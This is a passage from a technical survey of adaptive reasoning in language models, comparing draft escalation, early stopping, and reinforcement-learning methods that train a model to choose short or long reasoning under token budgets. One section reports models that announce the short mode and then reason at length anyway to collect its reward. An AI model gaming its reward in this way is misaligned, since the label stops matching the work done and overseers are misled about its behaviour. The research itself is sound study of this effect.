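Adding a draft uses more tokens on every question and lowers $a$, because three answers agree less often than two. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B's drafts agreed on 78.0% of questions with two drafts and 73.6% with three, but the share of accepted answers that were correct rose from 90.8% to 93.5%.

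Escalation can also shorten the average wait. DART took an average of 29.5 seconds per MATH-500 question, compared with 67.6 seconds for always reasoning. With both drafts running in parallel, questions whose drafts were accepted took 14.6 seconds. The averages imply that the rest took about 82 seconds, so users with the hardest questions wait longer than if the model had reasoned from the start.

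### Drafts that agree on a wrong answer

When the drafts agree on a wrong answer, the system returns it. Such agreement accounted for 36 of DART's 59 errors on MATH-500.

Suppose a draft is right with probability $p$ and gives wrong answer $j$ with probability $q_j$. Two independent drafts then agree on the right answer with probability $p^2$ and on a wrong one with probability $\sum_j q_j^2$. If the model gives the right answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 70% of the time, its drafts agree on that wrong answer 49% of the time and on the right one only 4%. If the long mode is right 95% of the time, using it only when the drafts disagree gives an accuracy of about 0.04 + 0.47 × 0.95 = 49%, which is 46 points lower than always using it. With three drafts, there is still a 34% chance that all of them give that wrong answer.

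Agreement is therefore most informative when wrong answers tend to differ from each other. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* reports that two wrong short answers from Qwen3-8B to the same question match 14% of the time on AIME, 38% on MATH-500 and 65% on GPQA-Diamond, where each question has only four options. On GPQA-Diamond, Lee and colleagues found no correlation between the drafts' agreement and whether the long mode would be right, and they exclude multiple-choice questions from DART's scope.

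Answering briefly first can also reduce accuracy with weaker models. With Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, DART scored 2.0 to 7.5 points lower on MATH-500 than always reasoning did.

The opposite error is to reason longer when it won't help. If the two drafts disagree on a question that the model can't answer with either short or long reasoning, the system spends tokens on both drafts and then wastes more on a long trace.

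### Switching modes within a response

Escalation makes a whole response either short or long, although a solution may contain one hard step among many routine ones. In *MixReasoning*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2025) let the model switch between short and long reasoning within a response. They trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights, on short correct solutions. The model writes concisely when the adapter is on and reasons at full length when it is off.

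The switch depends on how certain the model is about its next token. For each token, Lu and colleagues take the $k$ most likely candidates, with probabilities $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_k$, and compute

$$\text{confidence} = -\frac{\ln \pi_1 + \ln \pi_2 + \dots + \ln \pi_k}{k}.$$

This measure is high when one candidate token has nearly all the probability, because the others then have very little. If its average over the last 16 tokens falls below a threshold, the system discards those tokens and the model rewrites them in the long mode. The model returns to the concise mode when the average rises above a second, slightly higher threshold.

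On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B scored 92.8% with 3,483 tokens this way, compared with 92.3% and 5,104 tokens when it always reasoned at length. On AIME 2024, it scored 67.3% with 8,873 tokens, compared with 64.7% and 11,975 tokens. A random mixture of concise and long responses using the same number of tokens would score about 47% on AIME.

Accuracy depends heavily on where the model switches modes. Switching at random points scored 43.7% on AIME, about what the random mixture would score, and using the long mode where the model was most confident scored 38.3%. Relying on single tokens instead of a 16-token average also lowered accuracy, because the model switched too often and broke up its reasoning. The savings were smallest, at 13%, for Qwen3-14B on GPQA-Diamond. The method also needs a trained adapter and control over how the model generates text, which customers of a commercial service don't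 have.

### Stopping a trace once its answer has settled

Another approach starts in the long mode and tries to end the trace early. *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2025) introduced DEER, which pauses the model whenever it writes "Wait" and has it give a trial answer. If the average probability of the answer's tokens is above a threshold such as 0.95, DEER ends the trace and the model writes its final response. Otherwise, DEER discards the trial answer and the model continues reasoning.

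With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on MATH-500, DEER shortened responses by 43% and accuracy rose from 86.0% to 87.0%. With the same model on AMC 2023, accuracy fell from 82.5% to 77.5%, a difference of two problems out of 40. QwQ-32B sometimes kept reasoning after DEER had ended its trace. The 2026 conference version of *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* covers 11 models and reports traces 19.1–80.1% shorter on average, with slightly higher accuracy.

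Counting the tokens used for trial answers can erase the savings. Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026), in *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, reran DEER and counted these tokens. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, DEER saved 39.6% of tokens on MATH-500 but used 17.4% more than the full traces on GPQA-Diamond. On AIME 2024, accuracy fell from 50% to 40%. With Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B on GPQA-Diamond, DEER used about four times as many tokens as the full traces. Their own method prompts the model for a trial answer only when recent steps repeat earlier ones. It saved 26.2% of tokens on average across five models without lowering average accuracy.

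DEER's signal is also incomplete. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) distinguishes the probability $u$ that the current answer is correct from the probability $v$ that the eventual answer will be. Stopping raises accuracy only if $u > v$. If the operator also puts a price $\lambda$ on each token and expects $n$ more tokens of reasoning, stopping is worthwhile when

$$v - u < \lambda n.$$

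The left-hand side is the gain from reasoning further, but a confidence threshold depends only on $u$. On a question the model cannot solve, both probabilities stay near zero, so the model keeps reasoning to the end and gains nothing. The opposite failure occurs when a confident wrong answer stops a trace that would have corrected it. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) notes that Qwen3 models are often overconfident in their trial answers. For these models, DEER therefore adds the condition that the model must end its reasoning unprompted after the trial answer. On MATH-500, that condition alone gave higher accuracy than the confidence threshold alone.

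Other stopping rules wait until successive trial answers agree. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) gives an example in which Qwen3-32B works out someone's age, which is 109. After 0, 128, 256, 384, 512, 768 and 1,024 tokens of reasoning, the trial answers were 99, 99, 112, 119, 109, 109 and 109. A rule that stops at the first agreement would return 99. Trial answers from one trace share the same reasoning, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent drafts. In Min and colleagues' tests, a rule of this kind scored 61.8% on MATH-500 with the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 90.0% for full traces.

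Dong and colleagues compared stopping rules with the simpler method of cutting every trace at the same length and asking for an answer. They tuned each method so that stopping early would lose a correct answer from the full trace on at most 5% of all questions. Rules based on a single signal saved fewer tokens than the fixed-length cut in 13 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark.

A learned rule did better by combining eight features, including confidence, the stability of the answer and words such as "wait". It saved 10.4 to 17.0 percentage points more than the fixed cut on mathematics with Qwen3 models, but 4.4 to 14.3 points less on MMLU-Pro. Averaged over all 15 combinations, the learned rule saved 22.7% and the fixed cut 20.5%, so most of the benefit of early stopping didn't require looking at the individual question.

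The overhead of a trial answer depends on the serving software. If the software keeps the model's internal state for the text so far, a trial answer adds only the few tokens the model writes. In the age example, checking at every point and stopping after 768 tokens then uses 796 tokens, compared with 1,065 for the full trace. If the software must resend the text for each trial answer and again to resume reasoning, and resent tokens are priced at a quarter of output tokens, stopping early costs as much as about 1,630 output tokens, over 50% more than letting the model finish.

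### Which approach suits which budget

Reading a trial answer partway through a trace gives much more information than reading one before any reasoning. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2025) applied DEER's confidence signal once, before the model had reasoned, to choose between the modes. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH-500, this method chose the short mode for only 8.4% of questions and saved 4.6% of tokens. Min and colleagues' rerun, which read the same signal during the trace, saved 39.6% with the same model and benchmark, and neither method lost accuracy. When Tan and colleagues instead asked the model to state its confidence in words, accuracy was 82.6%, almost exactly what a random mixture of the modes would score with the same number of tokens.

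The extra information has to be worth the tokens it takes to get, and those tokens matter most when the budget is small. Suppose a short answer uses 500 tokens and a long one 4,500. A router that reads only the question uses one mode or the other, while escalation with two drafts spends 1,000 tokens before any long reasoning. The table shows the share of questions each method can send to the long mode within a given budget.

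| Average budget (tokens) | Router that reads the question | Escalation with two drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12.5% | 0% |
| 1,500 | 25% | 11% |
| 3,000 | 62.5% | 44% |
| 4,500 | 100% | 78% |

With a budget of 1,500 tokens per question, escalation matches the router's accuracy only if each of its long traces improves accuracy 2.25 times as much as each of the router's. At 3,000 tokens, the ratio falls to 1.4. Predicting from the question is therefore better when the budget is below about three short answers per question, or when users can't wait for drafts. Writing two drafts first is most useful when the budget is much larger than the drafts require but too small to use the long mode on every question. At 4,500 tokens, the operator can use the long mode every time.

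Early stopping suits budgets only slightly below the length of full traces. Dong and colleagues' learned rule cut Qwen3-8B's use on MATH-500 from about 4,300 tokens to 3,200, so early stopping alone can't meet a budget of 1,500 tokens per question. The short mode averaged under 700 tokens in Nie and colleagues' tests.

The choice also depends on what the model's provider allows. Comparing drafts requires only their text, so it works through a commercial service. Stopping a trace usually requires control over generation. Where developers can't turn reasoning off, as with GPT-6.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, the drafts would have to use the lowest effort level, which may still take many tokens. If low effort took 2,000 tokens and high effort 6,000, two drafts would have to agree on more than two-thirds of questions to save any tokens.

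## Training a model to choose its own mode

A reasoning model can also choose its own mode. Its first token sets the mode for the rest of the response, so choosing adds almost no computation when the model answers. Developers teach the choice by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many responses and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. This training also changes how the model responds in each mode, which an external router does not do. Most of the published methods date from 2025, and researchers tested them on small models, usually with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

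### How GRPO trains a choice

Most of these methods build on group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each question, the model writes a group of $G$ responses, often 8 or 16, and a program scores them, for example with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If response $i$ earns the reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s + \epsilon},$$

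where $\bar r$ is the group's mean reward, $s$ is the standard deviation of its rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training then makes every token in a response with a positive advantage more likely, and every token in a response with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the model writes four short responses and four long ones to a question, and all the long ones and two of the short ones are correct. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1.73. The average advantage is −0.58 for the short responses and +0.58 for the long ones, so training makes the model more likely to choose the long mode with its first token.

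Rewarding accuracy alone doesn't favour the short mode for using fewer tokens, so most methods add a bonus for short responses. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards can greatly magnify this bonus. If four of eight responses earn 1 and the other four earn 0, their advantages are +1 and −1. If all eight are correct but four earn 0.99 because they are slightly longer, the advantages are still +1 and −1. Some methods therefore subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

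### Why one mode takes over

In mode collapse, the model ends up choosing the same mode for every question. A short calculation shows how a small early advantage can cause it. Let $q$ be the probability that the model picks the short mode, and let $R_S$ and $R_L$ be the average rewards of the two modes. If training subtracts only the mean reward, the average push on $q$ (strictly, on its log-odds) is proportional to

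$$q\,(1-q)\,(R_S - R_L).$$

Training makes the model more likely to choose whichever mode gets the higher reward, however small the difference, until it hardly ever picks the other. When the probability of choosing the short mode is $q = 0.01$, a group of eight responses contains a short one only 7.7% of the time, so there is rarely any evidence of whether the short mode has since improved.

This would be the right behaviour if $q$ could move separately for each question, because each question would then settle on its better mode. Early in training it can't, because the model doesn't yet distinguish between questions. *Learning When to Think* (Tu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that adding an ellipsis at the start of the reasoning trace made some models skip reasoning on some problems, but the share of problems on which the model skipped reasoning was about the same at all eight difficulty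 levels. When the choice doesn't depend on the question, the average reward over all questions moves $q$ in the same direction for every question.

Which mode the model collapses to depends on the reward. *ARM* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) rewarded only accuracy, and its model settled on long reasoning within about 10 training steps. *Thinkless* (Fang, Ma and Wang, 2025) rewarded correct short answers slightly more than correct long ones, and with standard GRPO its model collapsed to short answers. Within 120 steps, fewer than 10 of roughly 1,000 responses per step were long. *AdaThinking-E* (2026) reports the same collapse to short answers, even after supervised training had taught the model both modes.

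A model can collapse to the long mode even when correct short answers earn a large bonus. Tu and colleagues first gave 2 points for a correct short answer and 1 for a correct long one, but took away a point for a wrong short answer, and their model collapsed to the long mode. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 37.5% in the short mode and 48.6% in the long one on their benchmarks. At those accuracies, a short answer earns 0.13 points on average and a long one 0.49.

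### Forcing half the responses into each mode

AdaptThink, the method of Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptThink*, starts from a constrained problem: use the short mode as often as possible without letting accuracy fall below that of the initial model. Turning the constraint into a penalty gives each response $y$ to question $x$ the advantage

$$A(x,y) = \delta\cdot\mathbb{1}[y\text{ is short}] + R(x,y) - \bar R_{\text{ref}}(x).$$

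$R$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $\bar R_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the initial model's accuracy on the question. The bonus $\delta$ favors the short mode when $p_{\text{short}}(x) + \delta > p_{\text{long}}(x)$, that is, when the gain from reasoning is below $\delta$. The short mode's accuracy must also come within $\delta$ of the initial model's. This is the price rule with the same number of extra tokens assumed for every question, so $\delta$ is the price of one whole long trace.

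The initial model never skips its reasoning, so ordinary sampling would produce no short responses to learn from. AdaptThink forces them:

1. Before training, the initial model answers each question 16 times, which gives $\bar R_{\text{ref}}(x)$.
2. At each training step, the model writes 16 responses per question. Half must begin with the marker that ends the reasoning trace, and half with an ordinary opening word such as "Alright".
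3. The formula gives each response its advantage.
4. The update weights each response by the ratio of its probability under the model to its probability under the forced sampling. This correction is called importance sampling.

Zhang and colleagues set $\delta$ to 5 points. Eight responses per mode are too few to measure a gain that small on a single question, so AdaptThink, like ThinkSwitcher, relies on averaging over many questions.

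Changing $\delta$ shifts the balance between accuracy and token use. On MATH-500, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 86.0% with 2,511 tokens at $\delta = 0$, and 78.2% with 1,272 tokens at $\delta = 0.1$. The share of short responses rose from 50% to 90%.

### Weighting the first token separately

Thinkless uses two special tokens, one for each mode. Fang and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on paired long and short solutions so that it could write both, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to choose between them. They attribute the collapse under standard GRPO to its averaging over tokens. The first token, which decides the mode, has a weight of $1/(T+1)$ in a response with $T$ tokens after it. That weight is about ten times as large in a 500-token answer as in a 5,000-token one, so the model learns faster from short responses than from long ones.

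Their variant, DeGRPO, gives the deciding token a fixed weight $\alpha$. If $\mathcal{L}_{i,t}$ is the usual GRPO term for token $t$ of response $i$, and token 0 is the deciding one, response $i$ contributes

$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{i,0} + \frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\mathcal{L}_{i,t}.$$

Fang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1/1,000, the weight the token would normally have in a response of about 1,000 tokens. The remedy therefore gives the token the same weight in responses of every length, rather than only raising it. A weight of 0.5 made the choice settle faster, but too early, and the model stopped giving short answers to questions that it would have learned to answer briefly with more training.

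With the smaller weight, the model first used the long mode more because that mode was more accurate, then returned to the short mode as its short answers improved. The table shows the results of both methods on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The starting figures differ because the two groups tested the model under different settings.

| Method | Questions | Initial model, long mode | After training | Share sent to the long mode |
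|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptThink | GSM8K | 79.0%, 978 tokens | 83.1%, 480 tokens | 13% |
| AdaptThink | MATH-500 | 80.6%, 4,887 | 82.0%, 1,782 | 23% |
| AdaptThink | AIME 2024 | 29.4%, 12,073 | 31.0%, 6,679 | 60% |
| Thinkless | GSM8K | 83.5%, 1,919 | 84.2%, 624 | 13% |
| Thinkless | MATH-500 | 86.1%, 5,675 | 81.8%, 2,555 | 52% |
| Thinkless | AIME 2024 | 28.0%, 18,063 | 27.3%, 7,099 | 100% |

Some of these savings come from shorter traces within the long mode rather than from choosing between modes. On AIME, Thinkless used the long mode for every problem and still cut tokens by 61%, so all of that saving came from shorter traces. AdaptThink with $\delta = 0$ chose the long mode for 99.8% of its AIME responses, yet it used 23% fewer tokens than the initial model and scored 5.4 points higher.

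Training a model to choose its mode also improves the short mode itself. The 7-billion-parameter AdaptThink model answered 99.6% of GSM8K questions in the short mode and scored 91.0%, while the initial model scored 85.1% in its short mode. The trained model's strategy on GSM8K is therefore nearly the same as always using the short mode, but with a better short mode. Measuring what the choice itself adds requires a comparison with models given the same training in only one mode.

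### Teaching the formats first

ARM can answer in four formats: a direct answer, brief reasoning, a short program or long reasoning. Wu and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on 10,800 questions, each with a solution in all four formats. The models learned the formats but not when to use each one. They used the formats in much the same proportions at every level of difficulty, and their direct answers to questions of medium difficulty were right only 35.2% of the time.

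The second stage is a version of GRPO that multiplies the reward of rare formats. If $F$ of the $G$ responses in a group share a format, then at step $t$ of $T$ the multiplier simplifies to

$$1 + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{G}{F} - 1\right)\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right).$$

In a group of eight, the only correct response in its format is weighted by 8 at the start of training, 4.5 halfway through and 1 at the end. The multiplier keeps the model using every format early on, and it fades so that the model doesn't end up preferring a format just because it is rare.

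Wu and colleagues report that, with a majority vote over eight answers, ARM's accuracy is on average less than 1% below that of ordinary GRPO, and it uses about 30% fewer tokens. With single answers, accuracy was lower by 2.1, 1.2 and 1.5 points for the 3-, 7- and 14-billion-parameter models. ARM can also follow an instruction to use one format throughout, which allows a fairer comparison because all the answers come from the same trained model. The table shows averages over seven benchmarks for the 7-billion-parameter version.

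| ARM-7B | Accuracy | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Always a direct answer | 46.2% | 13 |
| Always brief reasoning | 65.9% | 428 |
| Always a program | 67.5% | 497 |
| Always long reasoning | 74.5% | 1,047 |
| Model's own choice | 72.0% | 766 |
| Long reasoning only if the three shorter formats disagree | 75.2% | 1,856 |

A random mixture of programs and long reasoning would score about 70.9% with 766 tokens, so the learned choice adds about one point. The last row, a form of escalation, needs far more tokens than always reasoning at length because the answers from the three shorter formats disagreed on 55% of questions.

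The savings were largest on commonsense questions, where ARM-7B used 73% fewer tokens than the model trained with ordinary GRPO. On AIME 2025, it used 8% more. A follow-up, *ARM2* (2025), has five formats, adds a length penalty, and extends the approach to images and to programs that the system runs.

### When the label no longer fixes the length

A model can also earn the bonus for the short mode by announcing that mode and then reasoning at length. AutoThink, a three-stage training method from Tu and colleagues, shows how extensive this problem can be. The first stage keeps the model from collapsing into a single mode by lowering the rewards for whichever mode dominates a batch. If 75% of responses are long, a correct long answer earns 0.5 points instead of 1, and a wrong one earns −0.5 instead of 0. The second stage removes this adjustment and trains for accuracy, and the third rewards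 brevity.

The full training raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average on five mathematics benchmarks from 48.6% to 51.7% and cut its tokens from 10,633 to 5,108. Tu and colleagues then took the choice away from the trained model:

| Trained AutoThink model | Accuracy | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses for itself | 51.7% | 5,108 |
| Standard reasoning prompt | 52.1% | 5,408 |
| Forced to skip reasoning | 50.9% | 4,722 |

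A random mixture of the last two rows would score 51.6% with the same number of tokens as the first row. The learned choice therefore adds almost nothing, and nearly all of the improvement comes from changes in how the model writes in each mode. On AIME 2024, the model averaged 8,668 tokens when it was supposed to skip reasoning. Tu and colleagues list this as a limitation, since the model can put its reasoning after the marker that ends the trace.

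*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) found the same thing in models trained with reinforcement learning only in the short mode. Much of their improvement came from long-mode behaviour leaking into short answers. The leak isn't always large. Zhang and colleagues searched AdaptThink's short responses for words such as "Wait", and found that the share containing them rose during training from 0.9% to 4.2% in the 7-billion-parameter model and stayed near 8% in the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

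Training can cap the length of short-mode responses, but no single cap fits every question. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (2026) points out that answers to complex questions can exceed a low cap even without extra reasoning, while a high cap lets the model reason at length on simple questions. Its method sets a separate cap for each question, using the final solution that follows the trace in long-mode responses. The length of that solution indicates roughly how long an answer without extra reasoning should be.

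### Three modes with caps

Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) combined caps with several of the earlier remedies in *Learning When to Think*, which has the same main title as Tu and colleagues' paper. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on competition mathematics for 90 steps, without supervised preparation. The model begins each response with one of three words: "NoThink" for the quickest possible answer, "Short" for brief reasoning or "Long" for extended reasoning.

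A correct answer that runs to $L$ tokens after that word earns

$$r = \begin{cases} 1.3 \times 0.99984^{L} & \text{in NoThink,}\\ 1.2 \times 0.99994^{L} & \text{in Short,}\\ 1.0 & \text{in Long.}\end{cases}$$

Wrong answers earn 0, and a response that names no mode loses 0.5. NoThink starts with the highest reward but loses it fastest as the answer gets longer:

| Mode | 400 tokens | 800 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 6,000 tokens |
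|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoThink | 1.22 | 1.14 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Short | 1.17 | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Long | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

NoThink gives the highest reward up to about 800 tokens, Short from there to about 3,000, and Long beyond that. Kassenaar and colleagues subtract the mean reward but don't divide by the standard deviation, because the differences between modes are intentionally small.

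Three further devices keep the modes separate and in use.

- **Caps.** A NoThink answer that ends after 1,024 tokens counts as wrong, as does a Short answer that ends after 3,000. The model can't collect a short-mode reward for a long trace, and the long mode keeps an advantage on problems that need more room.
- **A balance term.** This adds $\beta\,(1/3 - f)$ to the advantage, where $f$ is the share of freely chosen responses in that mode and $\beta$ starts at 1. If only 5% of responses use NoThink, a correct one gets an extra 0.28. Correct answers can only receive a bonus and wrong answers only a penalty, and wrong Long answers are exempt from the penalty.
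- **A warm-up.** The initial model never names a mode. For the first 45 steps, two of the eight responses to each question must therefore start with each mode's word, and the model chooses freely in the other two.

All three modes survived in all three training runs. At the end, the model chose NoThink for about 20% of responses, Short for 32% and Long for 47%. From step 60, Kassenaar and colleagues gave correct answers the same reward in every mode, and they phased out the balance term by step 85. The caps alone had to keep the modes apart for only the last five steps, whereas collapse took 10 to 120 steps in other studies.

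The model's choice of mode follows difficulty. It mostly used NoThink on the easiest of the five MATH-500 levels and mostly Long on the hardest, although it never saw those levels in training. Long went from the most accurate mode early in training to the least accurate by the end, because the model was using it for the hard problems.

On MATH-500, mean length fell from 4,796 to 2,811 tokens, and accuracy fell from 79.6% to 78.2%. Kassenaar and colleagues also trained the same model in each mode alone, with the same data and settings, to provide a baseline for each fixed strategy. The fourth row of the table shows results for a random mixture of the two best-placed single-mode models, with the same mean tokens as the model that chooses its own mode.

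| Training | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoThink only | 66.8%, 1,096 tokens | 75.7%, 336 tokens | 12.1%, 3,768 tokens |
| Short only | 72.7%, 2,030 | 75.6%, 440 | 19.2%, 7,259 |
| Long only | 80.2%, 4,507 | 83.7%, 1,665 | 26.4%, 11,881 |
| Random mixture | 75.1%, 2,810 | 76.4%, 459 | 24.5%, 10,716 |
| Model chooses | 78.2%, 2,810 | 78.1%, 459 | 24.9%, 10,716 |

The model that chooses beats the mixture by 3.1 points on MATH-500 and 1.7 on GSM8K. On MATH-500, it uses 27% fewer tokens than a mixture with the same accuracy would need. It matches the mixture on AIME, where nearly every problem needs long reasoning. These results are stronger evidence that a learned choice helps than those from AdaptThink or Thinkless, although they come from one small model and one kind of training data.

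On GSM8K, token use fell by 76% from the initial model's 1,930, but accuracy also fell, from 83.1% to 78.1%. An operator whose budget allows the Long-only model's 1,665 tokens would get 83.7%.

The caps applied only during training. In the tests, the modes had no length limit, and the Short-only model averaged 7,259 tokens on AIME, more than twice the cap for that mode. The short modes would score lower if an operator enforced the caps in deployment, but the figures don't show by how much.

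### A task on which no problem needed the longer mode

Kassenaar and colleagues first tried two modes, Short and Long, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with the four arithmetic operations to reach a target. The model collapsed to one mode within 30 to 50 steps in every configuration. With no bonus for short answers it always chose Long, and with too large a bonus it always chose Short. Intermediate bonuses and a stronger balance term also failed to keep both modes in use.

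This was because correct solutions took about 300 tokens at both of the task's difficulty levels, and more tokens didn't help on the puzzles the model failed. When Kassenaar and colleagues used a cap to make the modes differ in length, accuracy was nearly the same in both. The gain from reasoning longer was therefore close to zero on every puzzle, including the hard ones.

On such a task, the model should always choose the mode that uses fewer tokens, so a collapse to Short would have been fine if Short had saved tokens. It didn't, because this version had no caps in training. Even when Short dominated, its responses averaged about 1,000 tokens, as many as Long's. A developer can identify such a task before training by running both modes on a sample of questions. If the long mode almost never solves a question that the short one fails, training the model to choose between them isn't worthwhile.

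### Training only the first token

If a single token sets the mode, training can be limited to that token. In *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) call this root-token policy optimisation (RPO). They first fine-tune a model on its own correct answers in both modes. The model then answers about 1,000 questions 16 times each, eight times per mode, and the update changes only the probability of the first token.

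Each response's reward is the number of correct answers that its mode produced on that question. RPO then standardises these rewards within each mode, across all the questions in the batch. A response has a positive advantage if its mode did better on that question than its average across the batch. If rewards have a similar spread in both modes, this pushes questions with an above-average gain from reasoning towards the long mode and the rest towards the short one. That makes collapse unlikely, but the dividing line depends on the other questions in the batch and doesn't account for token use. Kim and colleagues also multiply short-mode rewards by 1.0625 to favour short answers, but the standardisation cancels this constant factor.

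By one estimate, RPO needs about 2% of the training computation of AdaptThink. Most of that reduction comes from using 1,000 questions instead of 40,000. By the same estimate, updating only one token would reduce AdaptThink's computation to about 37% of its original amount. In a test with equal computation, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B scored 80.8% on MATH-500 when every token was updated, and it used the long mode for 90% of questions. With RPO, it scored 80.4% and used the long mode for 43%.

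The accuracy for the tokens spent is less impressive. The table averages MATH-500, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, with mean tokens in brackets.

| Model | Always short | Always long | After RPO | Random mixture, same tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 32.3% (2,352) | 58.3% (11,979) | 51.7% (10,100) | 53.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.4% (3,308) | 78.6% (11,970) | 62.0% (9,202) | 67.4% |
| EXAONE 4.0 1.2B | 37.6% (2,216) | 62.9% (14,356) | 48.2% (5,237) | 43.9% |

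RPO beats the random mixture on one of the three models. Kim and colleagues measure efficiency by the share of questions sent to the long mode, which makes the method look more efficient than token counts do. After RPO, Qwen3-8B sent only 56% of AIME 2024 problems to the long mode but still averaged 12,784 tokens, only about 10% fewer than the 14,184 it used when it always reasoned.

Kim and colleagues also propose checking any router by taking each question the model got wrong and running it again in the opposite mode. If the short answer was wrong and the long one is right, skipping the reasoning caused the error. If both are wrong, the choice of mode didn't matter.

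Kim and colleagues' results from this check look unreliable. On MATH-500, with a threshold that sent most questions to the long mode, they count 4 errors that the long mode would have fixed, 77 that the short mode would have fixed and none on which both modes fail. But 4 and 77 are the total numbers of errors that the model made in the short and long modes, respectively. Taken literally, the counts mean that the weaker short mode solved every problem the long mode had missed, yet the paper prints an example on which both modes failed. The figures therefore don't support the conclusion that the model errs mainly by reasoning when it doesn't need to. A sound version would also run the opposite mode several times.

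### Learning a length without named modes

Lyu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Budget Policy Optimization for Adaptive Reasoning*, train a model without named modes. They divide the training responses to each question into four groups, and each response begins with a sentence promising an answer within its group's limit of 512, 1,024, 2,048 or 2,560 tokens. Long responses can't disappear from training, because every question has a group with room for them. The model is supposed to learn how much reasoning each question needs, unlike models trained to obey a stated budget.

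For a correct response of $n$ tokens in a group with budget $b$, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases}\beta\cos\!\left(\dfrac{\pi b}{2L_{\max}}\right) & \text{if } n \le b,\\[2ex] \beta\cos\!\left(\dfrac{\pi n}{2L_{\max}}\right) - \alpha\,|n-b| & \text{if } n > b,\end{cases}$$

where $L_{\max}$ is the longest response allowed and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. Within its budget, a response gains nothing by being shorter, so the model has no reason to cut useful steps. Across groups, the smaller budget pays more for the same short answer. With $\beta = 1$ and $L_{\max} = 4{,}096$, for example, a correct 400-token answer earns 0.98 in the 512-token group and 0.56 in the 2,560-token group. On a question that needs 3,000 tokens, the larger budgets pay more, because the response overshoots them by less.

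One part of the advantage compares a group's average reward with the reward for staying within its budget, and the other compares each response with all the responses to the question. Starting from 1.5-billion-parameter models, Lyu and colleagues report that training cut token use by up to 60.6% and raised accuracy by 3.14% over four benchmarks. One trained model used 670 tokens on GSM8K and 5,606 on AIME 2025.

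They present that eightfold difference as adaptation to difficulty, but the model they started from, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, already used more tokens on harder questions. Before any such training, it used about six times as many tokens on AIME as on GSM8K in Kassenaar and colleagues' tests and about twelve times as many in Zhang and colleagues'. The eightfold difference alone therefore isn't enough to show that the model learned to match the length of its reasoning to the question.

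## Making the choice follow the budget

A model that has learned to reason longer on harder questions may still reason for the same length of time on each question whether it has 1,000 or 10,000 tokens per question. Its choices are difficulty-aware, whereas budget-aware choices also depend on the number of tokens available.

### A test for budget-awareness

We can tell the two apart by giving a system the same question under different token budgets and checking whether the mode changes when it should. In the earlier example with questions A to D, D should get the long mode with a budget of 10,000 tokens but not with 6,000. A system fails this test if it gives D the same mode at both budgets. It also fails if it only shortens every trace as the budget shrinks, because that saves tokens without changing which questions get them.

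Under a hard cap, the mode should change at the crossover budget. For Qwen3-8B on BIG-Bench Hard, the crossover is between 1,024 and 2,048 tokens, so a budget-aware router would send far fewer questions to the long mode at 512 tokens than at 2,048.

Routers with an adjustable threshold follow the budget by design when the budget is an average. With ThinkSwitcher, an operator with more tokens lowers the threshold on the predicted gain, and the questions with the next-largest predicted gains switch to the long mode. CLEAR and the greedy rule of Brown and colleagues also follow the budget, since both take it as an input.

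Adjusting the threshold isn't enough when the hard cap changes. ThinkSwitcher's training labels record how often each mode succeeded under one cap. Under a lower cap, some long traces no longer finish, so the predicted gains are too high, especially for the questions with the longest traces. This changes how the questions should be ranked, which no threshold can correct. To pass this version of the test, a router needs labels measured at several caps. Brown and colleagues' predictor has such labels, but only for 16 to 256 tokens of reasoning.

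Models trained to choose their own mode can fail both versions of the test. AdaptThink sets the penalty for a long trace during training, through its bonus for short answers, so a different budget requires another training run. Kassenaar and colleagues' three-mode model, trained with fixed caps, picks a mode from the question alone, so it makes the same choice whether the operator allows 500 tokens or 50,000. Lowering a commercial model's effort level does make it less likely to reason, but there are only a few coarse levels to choose from.

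### Four ways to give a model a budget

Once a system has allotted tokens to a question, the model still has to stay within that budget. The simplest approach is to state the number in the prompt. In *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked models to think step by step and use fewer than a stated number of tokens. Their method, TALE, sets that number by first having the model estimate the minimum it needs for the question.

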